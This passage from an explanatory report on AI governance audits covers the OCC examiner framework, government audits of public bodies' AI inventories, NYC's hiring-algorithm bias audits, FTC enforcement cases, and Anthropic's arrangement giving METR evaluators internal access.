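| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which letters does a clerk read first? |
| Oversight | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting | Who sees the monthly error rate? |
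| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | What happened when staff tried the manual fallback? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge | Can someone outside the team reproduce the 93%? |

The assurance pillar covers evidence that controls keep working. The OCC includes suppliers in this pillar, along with testing, documentation and internal audit, which makes sense for a bank whose most important evidence may be a vendor's report.

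Morrison Foerster summarise the practical suggestions. A bank can set the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing according to how important a use is. It can adapt its validation for a supplier's model or one that changes continuously, and review privacy again when the model or provider changes. Before launch and after any material change, it can document a system's intended and excluded uses, the data it may access, the actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Reports to managers can include audit results, incidents and exceptions to controls.

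The OCC also illustrates how a bank could sort uses into risk tiers. The tier can depend on the consequences of failure, how much of the decision the bank has handed over, and how closely people supervise the system. Technical sophistication is not a good guide. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the lender's late-payment predictor moved up a tier in May, when it began texting borrowers, even though the model had not changed.

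Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and does not require them to assess themselves against it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should adjust their work to a bank's size and the importance of each use of AI.

Banks will presumably study this framework anyway, because it tells them what an examiner may ask. The OCC has good reason to be cautious, since examiners turned SR 26-2's predecessor into a checklist. But an examiner who finds that a bank never tested its vendor's chatbot cannot cite the framework as a requirement the bank broke. The examiner has to base the criticism on something else, such as a law or the bank's own policy, so a bank with vague policies is harder to criticise.

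### What government auditors found in public bodies

Private companies rarely publish their internal audits. The best public evidence comes from government auditors, who have repeatedly found that public bodies do not know what AI they use.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO checked whether required fields were complete and dates consistent, then looked for missing systems by reading documents and interviewing officials.

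GAO found 62 entries with at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. One entry covered three different uses of a program that selects tax returns for audit. The IRS disagreed that these needed separate entries, but GAO's view was reasonable because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks.

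The inventory's omissions were worse. It left out tools that help build criminal cases, and the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the ID.me contract had not known the company was using AI. Purchasing staff had tried some keyword searches but had not reviewed all existing contracts for AI. They pointed out that contracts usually specify the result an agency wants, not the technology. The lender would have the same trouble if it searched its own contracts for "AI".

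The problem is not confined to the IRS:

- The US Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement goes back to 2020. Its officials told GAO (2026) that they could not determine why, because of staff turnover and a lack of documentation.
- In the Australian state of New South Wales, all ten agencies that auditors examined had an AI register, but four registers covered only the systems that had gone through a formal risk assessment. The systems most in need of attention were therefore the likeliest to be missing, according to the figures in the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026).
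- Dutch public bodies had published only 5% of their 433 AI systems in the national register, as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports.
- In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) complained that too few departments report openly on decisions made with algorithms.

The 70 Dutch organisations also said they had not assessed the risks of more than half their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because they had not set a goal. The Netherlands Court of Audit noted that organisations classify their own systems and have an incentive to choose "minimal risk", which brings fewer requirements. The National Audit Office of Lithuania reported that the country's public bodies do not identify or assess the risks of their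 AI, although 15.3% of them already use it.

New South Wales did better on this point. Of the 15 projects the auditors selected, 13 had the required assessment, and the other two predated the requirement. However, four projects had no cyber risk assessment, and only one of the ten agencies had considered the risks specific to AI when purchasing.

Most of these audits tested whether records existed and were complete. GAO's 62 faulty entries mainly had missing or muddled information, and GAO did not check each remaining entry against the software the IRS was running. The share of false records could therefore be much higher than the audits found.

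The New South Wales auditors came closer to testing whether records were accurate when they examined agencies' ratings of their own cyber security. Nine of ten agencies had kept evidence for their ratings, but when the auditors sampled the detailed requirements, four of the nine could not fully support their claims. Agencies can also report a control as "managed by a third party" without saying whether the third party has it in place, so the reports are least informative about outside suppliers.

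### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual independent bias audits of the automated tools that employers use to screen applicants. Employers must also publish a summary of each audit. If the lender hired staff in the city, the applicant scoring in its recruitment software could fall under this law.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of how well the city enforces that law. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools,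 staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

The difference between one and 17 is a good reason to have a second person repeat a review. The city had a complete record of 32 reviews, but it was almost useless as evidence that employers were complying.

The published bias audits are weak too. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 44 reports covering 116 of them. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

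The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which divides each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

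Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 30 applicants did not state their sex and the tool advanced nine of them. If those nine were men and the other 21 were women, the tool advanced 59 of 109 men and 40 of 121 women, and the ratio drops to 0.61. If the nine were women and the 21 were men, the tool advanced women at a slightly higher rate than men. Only 13% of the applicants did not state their sex, yet the audit can no longer show which sex was at a disadvantage. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could have breached the rule of thumb once they accounted for applicants with missing data. Other audits used test data that did not come from the employer's own applicants.

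### When missing or false records became legal cases

A record matters most when someone outside the organisation relies on it. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent tests found 53% accuracy on ordinary text, and the FTC alleged that the model had been developed for academic writing. Similarly, the 95% figure for the lender's filter may have come from typed letters. Workado must be able to support any future accuracy claims and keep the evidence.

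In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without first testing its accuracy or asking the vendors about it. One vendor expressly stated in its contract that it did not guarantee accuracy. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had assessed the security of many suppliers orally and kept no documentation, even for some it considered high-risk. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

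In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had not tested its AI underwriting models for unfair effects on particular groups. The settlement requires a system of fair-lending tests and risk assessments.

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The cases still suggest that regulators care less about a document's format than about whether a company tested its product and can prove it.

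Academic researchers can sometimes compare a company's documents with its code. In 2021, researchers at Northeastern University did this for pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants, and found that its bias checks worked largely as the company had described. The result is encouraging, but the company funded the audit and some of its employees helped write the paper. Without access to code or data, outsiders have to test behaviour. Researchers compared 500 Hugging Face model cards with the models' performance and found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

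### Outside assessors at Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic has begun to let outsiders examine its internal records. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic argues that outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions because some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors if published.

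Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

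An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), draws on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. The reviewers try to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence the public cannot see, so readers can tell which ones require taking METR's word.

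Critics doubt that an assessor can restrain the company that invited it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

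The most serious concern is METR's lack of authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners stationed inside large banks, but a bank examiner can order changes and cannot be asked to leave, while METR can only publish. The right to publish without a veto matters a good deal, since a company that expelled its assessor after a bad report would attract the attention it wanted to avoid, but that right does not help if the assessor softens the report in order to stay. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Working in the company's offices on its laptops is a mild form of dependence, though it is hard to see how else evaluators could get this much access.

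A good assessment also requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The lender will gain little directly from any of this, because these assessors concentrate on severe risks from the most capable models. No assessor is stationed at the company that made the lender's 7-billion-parameter base model, and METR's reports will not cover how well that model reads complaint letters.

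### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of audits often say that organisations learn to produce whatever the auditor reads, and some of the evidence above supports this. New York employers can satisfy Local Law 144 with a ratio calculated from incomplete data, and Dutch public bodies can avoid requirements by choosing a lower risk category.

US bank regulators have accepted a version of this criticism. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than concerns about process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The standards also limit how far back examiners can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since asked the regulators to drop these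 limits because they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

Both sides have a case. An examiner who criticises a blank field in the record of an AI writing assistant wastes the bank's time. But gaps in documentation are often the only early sign of a material risk. An untested loan-scoring model causes no visible loss until borrowers default, when it is too late for an examiner to prevent the damage.

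Audits lead organisations to change at least their records, policies and stated plans. The IRS began adding ID.me's AI to its inventory after GAO recommended doing so, and its criminal investigators planned to submit seven more uses. In February 2026, while GAO's draft report was with the IRS for comment, the agency issued a new policy with more detail on contracted and sensitive AI. New York City's enforcement agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations on the hiring law.

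These are changes to lists, policies and promises, which are easier to change than how staff work, and they may not last. The IRS introduced quality reviews of its inventory in 2024 but suspended them in early 2025 after losing staff. When auditors returned to New York City three years after the 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI, the city had only partly carried them out and still had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Across all subjects, repeat findings made up 42% of the New South Wales auditors' findings in 2026, up from 33% a year earlier.

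There is much less evidence that AI audits reduce harm to the public. Investigating what an organization does can reveal harm that reviewing its documents would miss. In 2021, the New South Wales Ombudsman found that the state's revenue agency had unlawfully used automation to take money from people's bank accounts without human oversight, in some cases emptying the accounts of vulnerable welfare recipients. The state auditor later told the agency to document its AI risks (iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*). Documentation might have prompted someone to question the practice sooner, but the Ombudsman exposed it by examining what the agency was doing to people.

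The lender's auditor can reduce the temptation to make paperwork look better than it is by spending less time on forms and more on rerunning tests, reading logs and planting errors, without announcing which systems will be audited next. A second random sample of 30 systems a year later may not show whether this worked. If it finds three wrong records instead of six, the rate will have fallen from 20% to 10%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The auditor will learn more by going back to the six systems that failed and checking, for instance, whether the late-payment predictor is still sending texts to borrowers.
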